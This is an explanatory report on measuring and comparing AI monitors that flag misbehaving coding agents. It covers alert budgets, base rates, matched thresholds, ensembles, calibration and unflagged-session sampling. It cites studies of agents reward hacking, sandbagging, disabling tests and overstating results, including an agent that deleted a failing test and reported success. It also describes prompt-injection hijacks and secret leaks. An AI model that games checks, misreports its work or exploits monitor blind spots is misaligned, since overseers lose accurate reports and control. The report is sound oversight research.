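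Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with two of METR's original judges, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest judge caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The newer models may explain little of the improvement on reward hacking. GPT-5 was already METR's best judge in 2025, and it caught 98% in the new test according to OpenTools' news summary, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*. A different selection of runs could explain much of the change, since eleven percentage points is only about eleven of the 103 runs.

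Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to assess any of the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept close to METR's wording to keep the results comparable. A monitor that refuses only some cases is harder to handle. If the evaluator drops those cases, the monitor is scored on a different and perhaps easier test. The evaluator should instead count each refusal the way the company's software would treat it, either as an alert, which uses up budget, or as an unflagged case.

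Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors can estimate how common misbehaviour is but are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case, because false alarms multiply as the auditors become more sensitive. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, but that ratio depends on the base rate. A monitor with a 98% catch rate and a 5% false positive rate would produce it at a base rate of about 3.3%. At the invented company's base rate of 1%, the same monitor would raise 495 false alarms for 98 catches, or about five for each. The false alarms alone would be about two and a half times the company's budget of 200 alerts. A ranking of monitors at a 5% false positive rate may not hold at monitor A's 1.4%, so the company needs results at its own budget.

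### Differences that a pooled score hides

A test set that combines several sources can give one impressive score to a monitor that does badly on the source most like real use. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, merged reward-hacking data from eleven public datasets and tested six language models as judges on 5,021 cases from six of them. The best pooled AUROC was 0.962. (AUROC is the chance that a random bad case outranks a random harmless one, the measure that Uetz and colleagues used for ranked alerts.) Two of the six sources, MALT and a dataset called TRACE, contain long records of agents using tools, while most of the other material is short answers and code. Five of the judges have results for all six sources:

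| Judge | False positive rate, all sources | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

Four of the five judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the agent records, and their catch rates there were about 25 to 28 points lower. The fifth, GPT-5 Nano, was more accurate on the agent records. It had the worst pooled score but the highest accuracy on MALT and TRACE, where it ranked third by AUROC. A company that chose judges for its coding agents by pooled score would have dropped it first.

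Pooling can also distort the score, because a pooled AUROC compares bad cases from one source with harmless cases from another. A judge can raise its score by distinguishing easy bad cases in one dataset from easy harmless ones in another, even if it struggles within each. The cause of the gap on agent records is less clear. MALT and TRACE differ from the other sources in length, format, kinds of misbehaviour and labelling, and Quan and colleagues could not separate the effects of these differences. They also left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the results don't cover very long sessions.

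All the false positive rates in the table come from the same threshold, a score of 50 out of 100. This threshold does not give every monitor the same alert budget. GPT-5 Nano gives high scores to many harmless cases, so it flagged about sixteen times as large a share of them as Gemini did.

The benchmark also shows how to divide the data. Quan and colleagues trained a small detector on several of the sources, and its AUROC on new cases from those sources was 0.997. When they left one source out of training and tested on it, the AUROC averaged 0.895 across the six sources, and on one of them training lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729. The detector had partly learned features specific to each dataset. Quan and colleagues also kept cases with identical prompts on the same side of the split. A company can similarly put all sessions from one project, or all attempts at one task, into the same set.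 Otherwise it may choose its thresholds on near copies of the sessions it scores.

Evaluators also have to give each monitor the same input it will have in deployment. Removing the agent's reasoning from the transcript raised one small judge's AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849 and lowered a stronger one's from 0.977 to 0.950. In METR's tests, removing the reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking but made sandbagging harder to catch, probably because some sandbagging leaves no sign outside the reasoning.

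### Reweighting to a realistic base rate

Test sets contain a far higher share of bad cases than real traffic does, and the company needs some estimate of the real share to correct for this. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used language-model judges to search about 8,600 real coding sessions for two behaviours. The sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from staff at Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. One behaviour was monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without permission, for example by switching off a test. The other was overselling, in which an agent misrepresents how well the work went. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the tests were converted.

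Zhang counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions had severe monitor evasion and 1.8% severe overselling. In Transluce's own traffic the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. These are flag rates of a judge, not true base rates, but the first identity for the flag rate converts one into the other:

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false positive rate)

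If the judge caught 80% of severe monitor evasion and had a false positive rate of 0.5%, a flag rate of 1.9% would mean a base rate of about 1.8%. With a false positive rate of 1%, the base rate would be about 1.1%. The near absence of flags in Transluce's traffic suggests that the judge rarely raises false alarms, at least on sessions like those. A base rate for one severe behaviour of anywhere from below 0.1% to about 2% therefore seems plausible, and the invented company's 1% falls within that range. Because the two collections differ, a company has good reason to measure its own base rate.

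To reweight a test set, the company gives each case a weight equal to the number of such cases in real traffic divided by the number in the test set. Suppose its test set has 500 bad sessions and 2,000 harmless ones, and it wants to represent a day with 100 and 9,900. Each bad session gets a weight of 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2, and each harmless one a weight of 9,900 ÷ 2,000 = 4.95. At its usual threshold, monitor A flags 300 of the bad sessions and 28 of the harmless ones. Its unweighted precision is 91%. The weighted count is

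300 × 0.2 + 28 × 4.95 = 60 + 139 = 199 alerts

and the precision is 30%, as on live traffic. To choose a threshold for a budget of 200 alerts, the company goes down the list of scores from the top, adding up weights until they reach 200. Each harmless session adds almost five alerts to the total, so the 28 harmless sessions with the highest scores largely decide where the threshold falls. With 20,000 harmless sessions, each would add only half an alert, and the threshold would be much steadier.

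The same arithmetic applied to a monitor with METR's best figures for reward hacking, a catch rate of 87% and a false positive rate of 5%, gives these results for 10,000 sessions:

| Base rate | Bad sessions caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,350 | 250 | 95% |
| 1.9% | 165 | 491 | 25% |
| 1% | 87 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

Each kind of misbehaviour also needs its own weight. If a monitor catches 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging, its overall catch rate is about 79% on a test set with MALT's proportions, where most of the misbehaviour is sandbagging, but 86% on traffic where nine in ten bad sessions are reward hacking. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of misbehaviour missing from the test set, or for differences between prompted and natural failures.

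### When reviewers read only flagged sessions

Live traffic avoids these differences between test and reality, but reviewers normally read only the sessions that a monitor flagged. Suppose the invented company runs monitors A and B side by side for a trial and hires enough reviewers to read all 345 sessions that either one flags. It learns that 75 are bad and 270 are harmless, but not how many of the 9,655 sessions that neither monitor flagged are bad, so it can't calculate a catch rate.

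Medical researchers have the same difficulty with screening tests, because doctors seldom perform a biopsy on someone whose test was clear. van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, explain that such a study can't estimate either test's catch rate but can estimate the ratio between them. If D is the unknown number of bad sessions, the catch rate is 75 ÷ D under the OR rule and 60 ÷ D for monitor A, and D cancels:

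(75 ÷ D) ÷ (60 ÷ D) = 75 ÷ 60 = 1.25

The unknown number of harmless sessions cancels in the same way, so the ratio of false positive rates is 270 ÷ 140 = 1.93. Pepe and Alonzo (2001) compare this to case-control studies, which can show how much a habit multiplies the risk of a disease but not how large the risk is. Similarly, the company can't tell whether its catch rate rose from 60% to 75% or from 20% to 25%.

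The ratios can also compare ways of combining monitors. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* (Broemeling, 2011) gives an invented example with two kinds of lung scan, in which doctors check every patient with at least one positive scan. The OR rule, which medical papers call "believe the positive", finds 35 cancers and the AND rule finds 14, a ratio of 2.5. The ratio for false positives is 6.5. For monitors A and B, the same two ratios are 75 ÷ 35 = 2.1 and 270 ÷ 20 = 13.5.

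*Comparing dichotomous screening tests* also suggests measuring the number of extra false positives for each extra bad session caught. Moving from A to the OR rule adds 130 false positives and catches 15 more bad sessions, or about 8.7 false positives per extra catch. Unlike the two ratios, this number depends on the base rate, and it would roughly double if bad sessions were half as common.

Reviewers must read everything that either monitor flags, or the comparison will favour whichever monitor is already in use. If the company read only A's alerts, it would credit B with the 35 bad sessions that both monitors caught but never see the 15 that only B caught, so adding B would appear to gain nothing.

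Both monitors should also run on the same sessions. If A runs one week and B the next, a change in the base rate will look like a difference between them. Van de Ven and colleagues discuss a cervical screening trial that randomly assigned women to have a doctor take their sample or to take it themselves. More women dropped out of the doctor-sampled group, and women who avoid screening tend to be at higher risk, so the ratio of cancers found could mislead even though the trial was randomised.

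### How many unflagged sessions to read

To calculate an absolute catch rate, the company needs to know how many bad sessions both monitors missed. If it assumed there were none, it would calculate A's catch rate as 60 ÷ 75, or 80%, and the ensemble's as 100%, when the true figures are 60% and 75%. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* reports absolute rates on the grounds that women who test negative on all three of its tests almost never have the disease. The invented company can't assume that sessions neither monitor flags are almost never bad.

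It could also infer the number from the overlap between the monitors. Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, adapt a method that biologists use to count animals. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the two monitors catch bad sessions independently. B caught 35 of the 60 bad sessions that A caught, so B should have caught the same share of all bad sessions. B caught 50 in total, which puts the number of bad sessions at

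60 × 50 ÷ 35 ≈ 86

The true number is 100. The estimate is too low because both monitors tend to miss the same hard sessions. This is likely when AI monitors read the same transcript, and the low estimate makes them look better than they are.

The dependable way to estimate the catch rate is to read a random sample of the unflagged sessions. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the calculation with 500 imaginary patients. Of 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among biopsied patients alone, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, there are about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so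 the catch rate is 67 ÷ 117, or 57%.

Each cancer found after a normal scan stands for ten, so a small change in their number changes the estimate a lot. With two such cancers the estimate would have been 77%, and with one it would have been 87%. The correction also assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. Alonzo notes in a review of such methods that each makes some assumption about why labels are missing. If the company reads unflagged sessions because users complained about them, it can't scale up the results as though it had chosen those sessions at random.

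The invented company has 9,655 unflagged sessions a day, of which 25, or one in 386, are bad. A sample of 300 would contain no bad sessions 46% of the time. If a share r of unflagged sessions is bad, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − r)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until r reaches about 3 ÷ n. Finding no bad sessions in a sample of 300 is therefore compatible with a share of up to 1%, or 97 missed sessions a day, and A's catch rate could be as low as 35%.

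The sample has to be large enough to contain several missed sessions:

sample size ≈ missed sessions wanted ÷ share of unflagged sessions that are bad

To find about ten missed sessions, the company must read 10 ÷ (25 ÷ 9,655), or roughly 3,860 sessions, which is 129 a day for 30 days. At six minutes per session, plus 40 minutes for each bad one found, this would take slightly more than two of the ten reviewers the full month. If they find exactly ten, the 95% confidence interval is 12 to 46 missed sessions a day, which puts A's catch rate between 50% and 69%. Finding 40 would narrow that range to between 55% and 65%, but would require reading about 15,400 sessions and take nearly the whole team's time for a month.

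An AI judge could read the sample first. With a catch rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, it would pass about 200 of the 3,860 sessions to reviewers, including eight of the ten bad ones. The company would then divide eight by the judge's catch rate to allow for its misses. That rate comes from a test set, and it is probably too high for these sessions, which two other monitors have already missed. Reviewers can check the rate by reading some of the sessions that the judge cleared, but bad sessions are even rarer among those, so a useful check again takes many readings.

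The company can skip the sample if it only has to choose between monitors, because the ratios from flagged sessions are enough to rank them. It needs the sample to find out how much bad behaviour gets past all the monitors.

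## Holding every monitor and ensemble to the same budget

With labelled sessions in hand, the invented company can compare monitor A with an ensemble of A and B. The outcome depends on what it holds equal between them, and each reasonable choice answers a different question:

| Held equal | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Alerts | Which catches more if reviewers open 200 sessions a day? |
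| False positive rate | Which catches more if it disturbs the same share of harmless sessions? |
| Reviewer minutes | Which catches more with the same ten reviewers? |
| Computing cost | Which catches more for the same spending on monitors? |

### Alerts, false positives, minutes and cost

When people review every flag, it makes sense to give each monitor and ensemble the same number of alerts, because each alert is a session someone has to open. When a flag automatically blocks an action, it often makes more sense to limit the false positive rate, because only the blocks on harmless actions are a problem.

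A 2% limit on the false positive rate is easy to confuse with the company's budget of 200 alerts a day. The 2% limit allows 198 false alarms a day and any number of correct alerts. Under it, Monitor A would raise at least 258 alerts a day, and a monitor that caught more bad cases would raise even more. The difference between the two limits shrinks as bad cases become rarer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) makes this point about a study by Greenblatt and colleagues that let reviewers audit 2% of all cases.

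The same monitor usually wins whether the limit is on alerts or on false alarms. At 200 alerts, A has 60 catches and 140 false alarms, while B has 50 and 150. If the company instead allowed each monitor 145 false alarms, A would still catch at least 60 and B at most 50. The same is true for any limit between 140 and 150 false alarms. Outside that range, such as at a limit of 198, the order can change.

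An alert budget makes little sense on a test set with a high proportion of bad cases. If half of 3,000 test cases are bad, a budget of 2% allows 60 alerts, so even a perfect monitor could catch only 60 of the 1,500 bad cases. The company can either reweight the cases to match its real base rate before applying the budget or compare monitors at the same false positive rate. Pramod and colleagues chose a false positive rate of 10%. Their thresholds depend only on scores for harmless transcripts, so the proportion of attacks in the benchmark doesn't affect the thresholds.

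Giving every monitor the same number of reviewer minutes would penalise a monitor for its catches, but minutes matter when one monitor's alerts are quicker to read. Suppose a judge's written reasons help reviewers find the right part of the transcript and cut the first reading from six minutes to four. With precision at 30%, the average alert would take 16 minutes instead of 18, and the team could review 225 a day. It would then be fair to allow that judge 225 alerts, compared with 200 for a probe that gives only a number.

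The compute a monitor uses depends mostly on how much text it reads and writes, and how often. In a session of 100 messages with 500 tokens each, a judge that reads every message once reads 50,000 tokens. A judge that rereads the session so far after each message reads about 2.5 million. Using an ensemble multiplies the compute again. To keep compute equal, an ensemble of seven judges should be compared with a single judge run seven times with its scores averaged, since some of the ensemble's advantage may come from the extra runs.

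Which monitor is better can depend on whether compute or the false alarm rate is held equal. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of spotting wrong solutions to maths problems. One used scores from a separate verifier model, and the other used the solving model's own confidence in each word, which takes almost no extra compute to collect. At a false alarm rate of around 30%, monitors built on the verifier caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while those built on confidence caught about half. A developer without the compute to run a second model would still have to use the confidence scores. For most comparisons, it is enough to hold alerts equal and report the compute each monitor uses.

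### Precision among the cases that reviewers check

Precision and catch rate rank monitors the same way when each raises the same number of alerts, so the company can report either one as long as every candidate uses its whole budget. The AND rule's precision of 64% comes from only 55 alerts, 35 of which were catches. Dividing those 35 catches by the 200 sessions reviewers could have opened gives 17.5%, below A's 30% and B's 25%, which is the same order as their catch rates.

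Fraud investigators have used a measure like this for years. A bank's investigators check suspicious payments by phoning the cardholder, and they have time for only a few calls. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues therefore measure the share of fraudulent cards among the k cards that investigators check each day. They count several suspicious payments on one card as one alert, because the investigator reviews all the card's recent payments in one call.

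This share cannot reach 1 when fewer than k cards are fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give the example of 100 checks that find 40 of the day's 50 fraudulent cards. The precision is 0.4 and cannot exceed 0.5, so they also report an adjusted figure, 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which is the catch rate. They recommend precision for daily use, because the number of missed frauds is known only after customers complain, and the adjusted figure for tests on past data. Both figures rank classifiers in the same order.

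The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* works through the calculation on simulated payments. On one day, the 100 payments with the highest scores included 26 of the 55 frauds. To count compromised cards instead of fraudulent payments, the handbook gives each customer the highest score among their payments and ranks the customers. The top 100 customers included 24 of the 50 whose cards were compromised. The same grouping works for agents, with sessions in place of customers and commands in place of payments.

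### Why default verdicts are not comparable

A judge that answers only yes or no also has a threshold, set implicitly by the model and the prompt. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked 22 language models for such verdicts on 1,505 bad responses and 1,505 matching harmless ones. Models that missed fewer bad responses tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two error rates was −0.54). GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed few bad responses but raised moderately more false alarms, while gpt-oss-120b and Grok 4 Fast rarely flagged harmless responses. Ranking models by miss rate would therefore partly reward them for flagging more readily.

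The correlation is only moderate, and many models did worse than some other model on both error rates. In those cases we can tell from the verdicts which of the two is better, at least at those settings. But if one model misses less but raises more false alarms, we can't tell from the verdicts which would catch more at an equal number of alerts.

Prompts and training also move the hidden threshold. When Yang, Hu and colleagues told monitors to quote evidence for any misbehaviour they found, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but raised far more false alarms. A small model they trained on examples of sycophancy missed little in almost every category, including ones it had not trained on, but it also flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless responses.

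The remedy is to get a score from every monitor. A judge can rate suspicion from 1 to 10. For classifiers that answer "safe" or "unsafe", Pramod and colleagues used the probability that the model gives to "unsafe". A hand-written rule may have no score. If it flags 400 sessions, 80 of them bad, reviewers with time for 200 could open a random half and find about 40 bad ones, which is the number to compare with A's 60.

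### Setting matched thresholds step by step

Matched thresholds hold an ensemble to the budget of a single monitor. The company can set them as follows:

1. Run every monitor on the same recent traffic, with the exclusions it will have in use, and give each session one score per monitor. This step needs no labels.
2. For a single monitor, place the threshold so that the budgeted share of sessions scores above it. With a budget of 2%, that is the 98th percentile, and on a day of 10,000 sessions it leaves the top 200.
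3. For an ensemble, start with the thresholds its members had alone and count the sessions that at least one member flags, each of them once. For A and B the total is 345.
4. Raise the members' thresholds together until the total fits. With 100 alerts each, A and B could not exceed 200 between them. With 115 each they share 30, and the total is 115 + 115 − 30 = 200.
5. Freeze all the thresholds, run every candidate on fresh labelled sessions, and report how many alerts each one raised there as well as how many bad sessions it caught.

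At these thresholds, the ensemble catches 63 bad sessions and raises 137 false alarms, a precision of 31.5%. Monitor A alone catches 60 and raises 140, a precision of 30%. The ensemble caught 75 at frozen thresholds, so its lead over A has shrunk from fifteen catches to three. Investigating those three would take reviewers another two hours a day.

A formula gives a starting point for step 4. If m monitors raise false alarms independently and the OR rule may have a false positive rate of α in total, each member can have a rate of

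p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m)

With a total of 1%, two independent members get about 0.50% each and seven get about 0.14% each. Monitors that raised exactly the same false alarms could each keep the full 1%. Most real monitors fall between these cases, so the company should count the actual total instead of relying on the formula. If the alerts of A and B were independent, each monitor would get about 100, but each gets 115 because they often flag the same sessions.

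The company doesn't have to divide the alerts equally. It could give the stronger monitor more, or combine the scores in some other way before setting a single threshold. One possible split gives A all 200 alerts and B none, so the best split can never look worse than A alone on the sessions used to choose it. That is why step 5 calls for fresh sessions.

### Tied scores

Step 2 assumes that the threshold can go anywhere in the list, but a judge that scores from 1 to 10 gives many sessions the same score. Pramod and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 score transcripts of attacks in which a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts, and a threshold of 10 flagged none. To flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts, they had to use the threshold of 10, at which the judge caught 55% of the attacks.

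Most of the other models caught more than 90% with the same prompts, yet Haiku's AUROC was about as high as theirs. Tied scores probably explain much of the gap. Haiku gave each message a single whole-number score, whereas for most of the other models Pramod and colleagues averaged five scores per message. An average of five such scores can take 46 values instead of ten.

Some monitors have no usable threshold. In a test with malicious instructions hidden in tool results, one judge gave its top score to 63% of harmless transcripts, so any threshold that flagged anything flagged at least 63% of them.

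In a comparison, a random draw among tied sessions lets every candidate use exactly 200 alerts. If a judge gives 150 sessions a 10 and another 250 a 9, reviewers open all 150 sessions scored 10 and a random 50 of those scored 9. The expected number of catches is the number of bad sessions among the 10s plus a fifth of the number among the 9s. The company can calculate this without drawing a sample.

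### Thresholds set on too few cases

A threshold for a false positive rate of 1% depends on the harmless cases with the highest 1% of scores. The standard error of the rate is

√(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ n)

which is 0.1 percentage points with 10,000 harmless cases and 0.44 points with 500. With 500 cases, only about five determine where the threshold falls, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2%. Ensembles need even more data. At 0.14% each, seven monitors would have less than one harmless case in 500 above their individual thresholds.

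Pramod and colleagues show that monitors set to the same target can end up with very different false positive rates. In one test they set thresholds on about 58 harmless transcripts, aiming for a false positive rate of 10%, and applied them to 525 new ones. One monitor flagged 13% of the new harmless transcripts and another flagged 1.3%. Small samples and tied scores both contributed to the gap. The first monitor caught 96% of attacks and the second 54%, but comparing only those catch rates would hide the difference in false positives.

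Conformal calibration takes the size of the sample into account. In the version that Schirmer and colleagues use, the company collects n harmless cases and picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(false alarms among the n cases + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target rate

For a target of 1%, this allows 99 false alarms in 10,000 cases and 4 in 500. With fewer than 99 cases, no threshold qualifies, so the monitor cannot raise any alerts.

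A new harmless case from the same traffic is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the harmless cases used to set the threshold. With 500 of those cases, a threshold that allows four false alarms equals the fifth-highest score. The new case exceeds it only if it ranks among the top five of 501, which has a probability of at most 5 ÷ 501, or just under 1%.

That guarantee is an average over all the samples the company might have collected, but the company has only one. With 500 cases, about 44% of possible samples would give a threshold whose true rate is above 1%. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) set a failure monitor's alerts at a nominal 10% in a similar way, and they also point out that the limit holds only in expectation.

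A stricter version keeps the true rate within the target for at least 95% of possible samples. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how many harmless cases this takes. Suppose the target is 5% and the threshold is the highest of n scores. The threshold is too low only if none of the n cases falls in the top 5% of the distribution. The chance of that is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. For a target of 1% the company needs 299 cases, and for 0.14% nearly 2,100.

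The extra confidence lowers the catch rate. With 500 cases and a target of 1%, the stricter version allows one false alarm in the sample instead of four, so the monitor's false alarm rate would average about 0.4%. With 10,000 cases it allows about 83 instead of 99, so the catch rate falls only slightly. Neither version guarantees any particular catch rate. For an ensemble, the calculation also requires a single setting that controls all the members' thresholds, so the company has to decide beforehand, using other data, how those thresholds move together.

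### When the traffic changes

All these calculations assume that future traffic will resemble the sample. Gao tested this assumption with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool's output contains instructions that try to hijack the agent. A probe read the agent's activations just after the agent had seen the instructions and predicted whether it would obey them. Gao used 100 harmless cases to set the threshold, with 95% confidence that the false positive rate would stay below 10%. On 75 new harmless cases, the rate was 18.7%.

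Chance alone would produce this many false alarms about once in 600 attempts. The new cases came from the same benchmark and agent, but the tasks were different, and that may have been enough to shift the scores. A company whose agents get a new model or a new kind of customer should expect similar unplanned changes in its false alarm rate. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found substantial drift in ten months of card payments, as customers changed their habits and fraudsters changed their methods.

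Drift in the flag rate is easy to detect because counting flags requires no labels. If the invented company's daily count varied only by chance, its standard deviation would be about 14, so several days in a row above 240 would mean that something had changed. The company can then reset the thresholds using recent traffic. In a comparison, it should reset every candidate's thresholds on the same days, or the candidate with the most recent thresholds will have an advantage.

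Resetting the threshold can also hide a rise in bad sessions. If the company reset it every day to flag 200 sessions, it would still flag 200 after the number of bad sessions doubled. The company should therefore keep recording how many sessions would have exceeded the old threshold.

An offline monitor can avoid setting a threshold in advance by ranking the whole day's sessions and passing the top 200 to reviewers. A monitor that blocks actions as they happen needs a threshold set in advance, so the number of alerts will vary with the traffic.

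### Counting calls instead of sessions

Many monitors score each call, and papers often report the false positive rate per call. A call is each time the agent's model produces a message or command. A session has many calls, so the share of sessions flagged can be far higher. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) tested a probe on an agent that held a secret, such as a password for publishing software, while another agent repeatedly asked for it over up to 20 rounds. The probe scored each call before the agent wrote anything, and Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in episodes where nobody asked for the secret.

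On new episodes, the probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. In episodes where the agent refused throughout, it flagged 5.5% of calls. But a typical refusing episode had 23 scored calls, and 59% of these episodes had at least one flag. If flags at the nominal rate were independent, the share would be

1 − 0.95²³ = 69%

The true share is lower because flags cluster in the same episodes. The formula is the same as the one for dividing a false positive rate among ensemble members, because a rule that flags a session if any call looks suspicious is an OR rule over calls.

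Whether to measure the false positive rate per call or per session depends on what reviewers open. If each flag sends them a single call, the rate per call determines their workload. If they read the whole session, or if the flag stops the agent, the rate per session matters. When Raghav raised the threshold until only about 5% of refusing episodes had a flag, the probe caught 26% of leaking episodes. A 5% false positive rate can therefore describe a probe that catches most leaks or one that misses most of them, depending on how the rate is counted.

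At the invented company, with 23 calls per session, a threshold that flagged 2% of calls independently would flag about 3,700 sessions a day. To stay within 200, the company could flag only about 0.09% of calls. The simplest solution is to score each session by its highest-scoring call and set the threshold on the session scores. This also makes the comparison fairer when one monitor scores every message and another scores only the agent's actions, because the first otherwise has more chances to raise an alert. The threshold must be set on sessions that weren't used to train the monitor. When Raghav set a per-episode threshold on the probe's own training episodes, the probe flagged 29% of refusing episodes in the test instead of about 5%.

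Session counts can hide bad timing, however. A session counts as caught if the monitor flags any part of it, even a harmless step long before the agent does anything wrong. Pramod and colleagues also used a stricter count, which required the first flag to fall between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. One judge caught 96% of attacks under the usual count but only 17% under the stricter one, mostly because its first flag came too early. Huang and colleagues found that an older method for predicting failures caught most failed runs on three benchmarks, but only just before they ended. Reviewers who read whole transcripts afterwards can ignore this timing, but a company that wants to interrupt its agents should count only the flags that arrive in time.

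### Comparing at several budgets

A comparison at one budget may no longer apply if a reviewer leaves and the budget shrinks. AUROC, which averages over every possible threshold, is a poor substitute. One of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 on AgentDojo but caught none of the 38 hijacked cases at the 5% threshold and only four at the 10% threshold. In another experiment, Gao trained a probe to do well at false positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its catch rate at the 10% threshold rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Gao had already seen the test results when designing this probe, and a similar attempt at 5% failed, so the experiment shows only that AUROC and catch rate can move in opposite directions.

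The benefit of combining monitors can also depend on the budget. When Gao combined a probe with a text classifier to detect high-stakes requests, the pair caught 64% of them at the 5% setting, compared with 38% for the text classifier alone. At the 10% setting, the pair caught 74% and the classifier 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. The actual false positive rates were all below 5% and differed between the monitors, so part of each gap may be due to unequal budgets.

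To show such changes, the invented company could plot how many bad sessions A, B and the ensemble each catch at 50, 100, 200 and 400 alerts a day, resetting the ensemble's thresholds for each budget. It should name 200 as the main budget before it sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever budget favours the ensemble.

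## Separating complementary catches from extra alerts

With frozen thresholds, where each monitor keeps the cut-off it had on its own, the invented company's ensemble catches 75 bad sessions a day and monitor A alone catches 60. To find out where the other 15 come from, the company can sort every session by which monitors flag it, with bad and harmless sessions in separate columns:

| Monitors that flag the session | Bad | Harmless | Total | Share that are bad |
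|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 35 | 20 | 55 | 64% |
| A only | 25 | 120 | 145 | 17.2% |
| B only | 15 | 130 | 145 | 10.3% |
| Neither | 25 | 9,630 | 9,655 | 0.3% |

An exclusive catch is a bad session that only one monitor in the ensemble flags. B has 15 exclusive catches and 130 false alarms that no other monitor raises, so its exclusive alerts have a precision of 10.3%. B's precision over all its alerts is 25%, but most of its catches are the 35 bad sessions that A also catches. A company that already runs A should judge B by the 10.3%.

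The two columns should stay separate because overlap has opposite effects in them. If A and B flagged sessions independently, their flags would overlap on 30 bad sessions and about two harmless ones. They actually overlap on 35 and 20. As a result, the ensemble catches five fewer bad sessions, but reviewers also get about 18 fewer alerts on harmless ones. The overall agreement rate doesn't show either effect. A and B agree on 97.1% of sessions, almost entirely because neither flags the ordinary ones.

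With three monitors, the table has eight rows, and exclusive catches become easier to misread. Suppose the company adds a monitor C that is nearly a copy of B. Neither B nor C then has many exclusive catches, so both look useless. But if the company removed both, it would miss the 15 bad sessions that B catches and A doesn't. It should therefore remove one monitor at a time and rebuild the table after each removal.

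### Three other ways to use 145 alerts

The catches that only B made took 145 extra alerts, which the company could have used in other ways. Three controls show what it would have caught by doing so.

The simplest control is to flag 145 sessions at random. A leaves 9,800 sessions unflagged, 40 of them bad, so a random 145 would contain

145 × 40 ÷ 9,800 ≈ 0.6

bad sessions on average. B's 15 is far better, but any monitor with some ability to recognise bad sessions would pass this test on live traffic. The control matters more on test sets with many bad cases. In the company's test set of 500 bad and 2,000 harmless sessions, A leaves 200 bad and 1,972 harmless ones unflagged, and a random 145 of those would include about 13 bad ones. A worthless second monitor could therefore seem to add a dozen catches if nobody reweighted the test set.

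A harder control is to lower A's threshold until A also flags 345 sessions. The 145 sessions this adds include 10 bad ones, a precision of 6.9%.

| The 145 extra alerts | Bad | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sessions | 0.6 | 144.4 | 0.4% |
| A's next 145 | 10 | 135 | 6.9% |
| B's exclusive alerts | 15 | 130 | 10.3% |

To run this control on live traffic, the company needs labels for A's next 145 sessions, so reviewers have to read those as well as everything that A and B flag. That would take 1,270 minutes, or three and a half reviewers for a day, but less if B has already flagged some of the same sessions. Without those labels, the company can count B's exclusive catches but can't compare them with the catches in A's next 145 sessions.

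The third control is a second run of A. If A is a probe or classifier that always gives a session the same score, the second run changes nothing. A language-model judge can score the same session differently each time, so two runs catch some sessions that one would miss. The company would run A twice, loosen both runs' thresholds equally until they flag 345 sessions together, and count the catches. If two runs of A caught 73, the company could credit only two of the 75 catches to B being a different monitor.

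The second control splits the gain of 15 bad sessions into two parts. A would have caught 10 more just by raising 145 more alerts, so 10 of the 15 are budget inflation. The other five are complementary coverage, the gain that remains when both sides raise the same number of alerts.

### Why the answer changes with the budget

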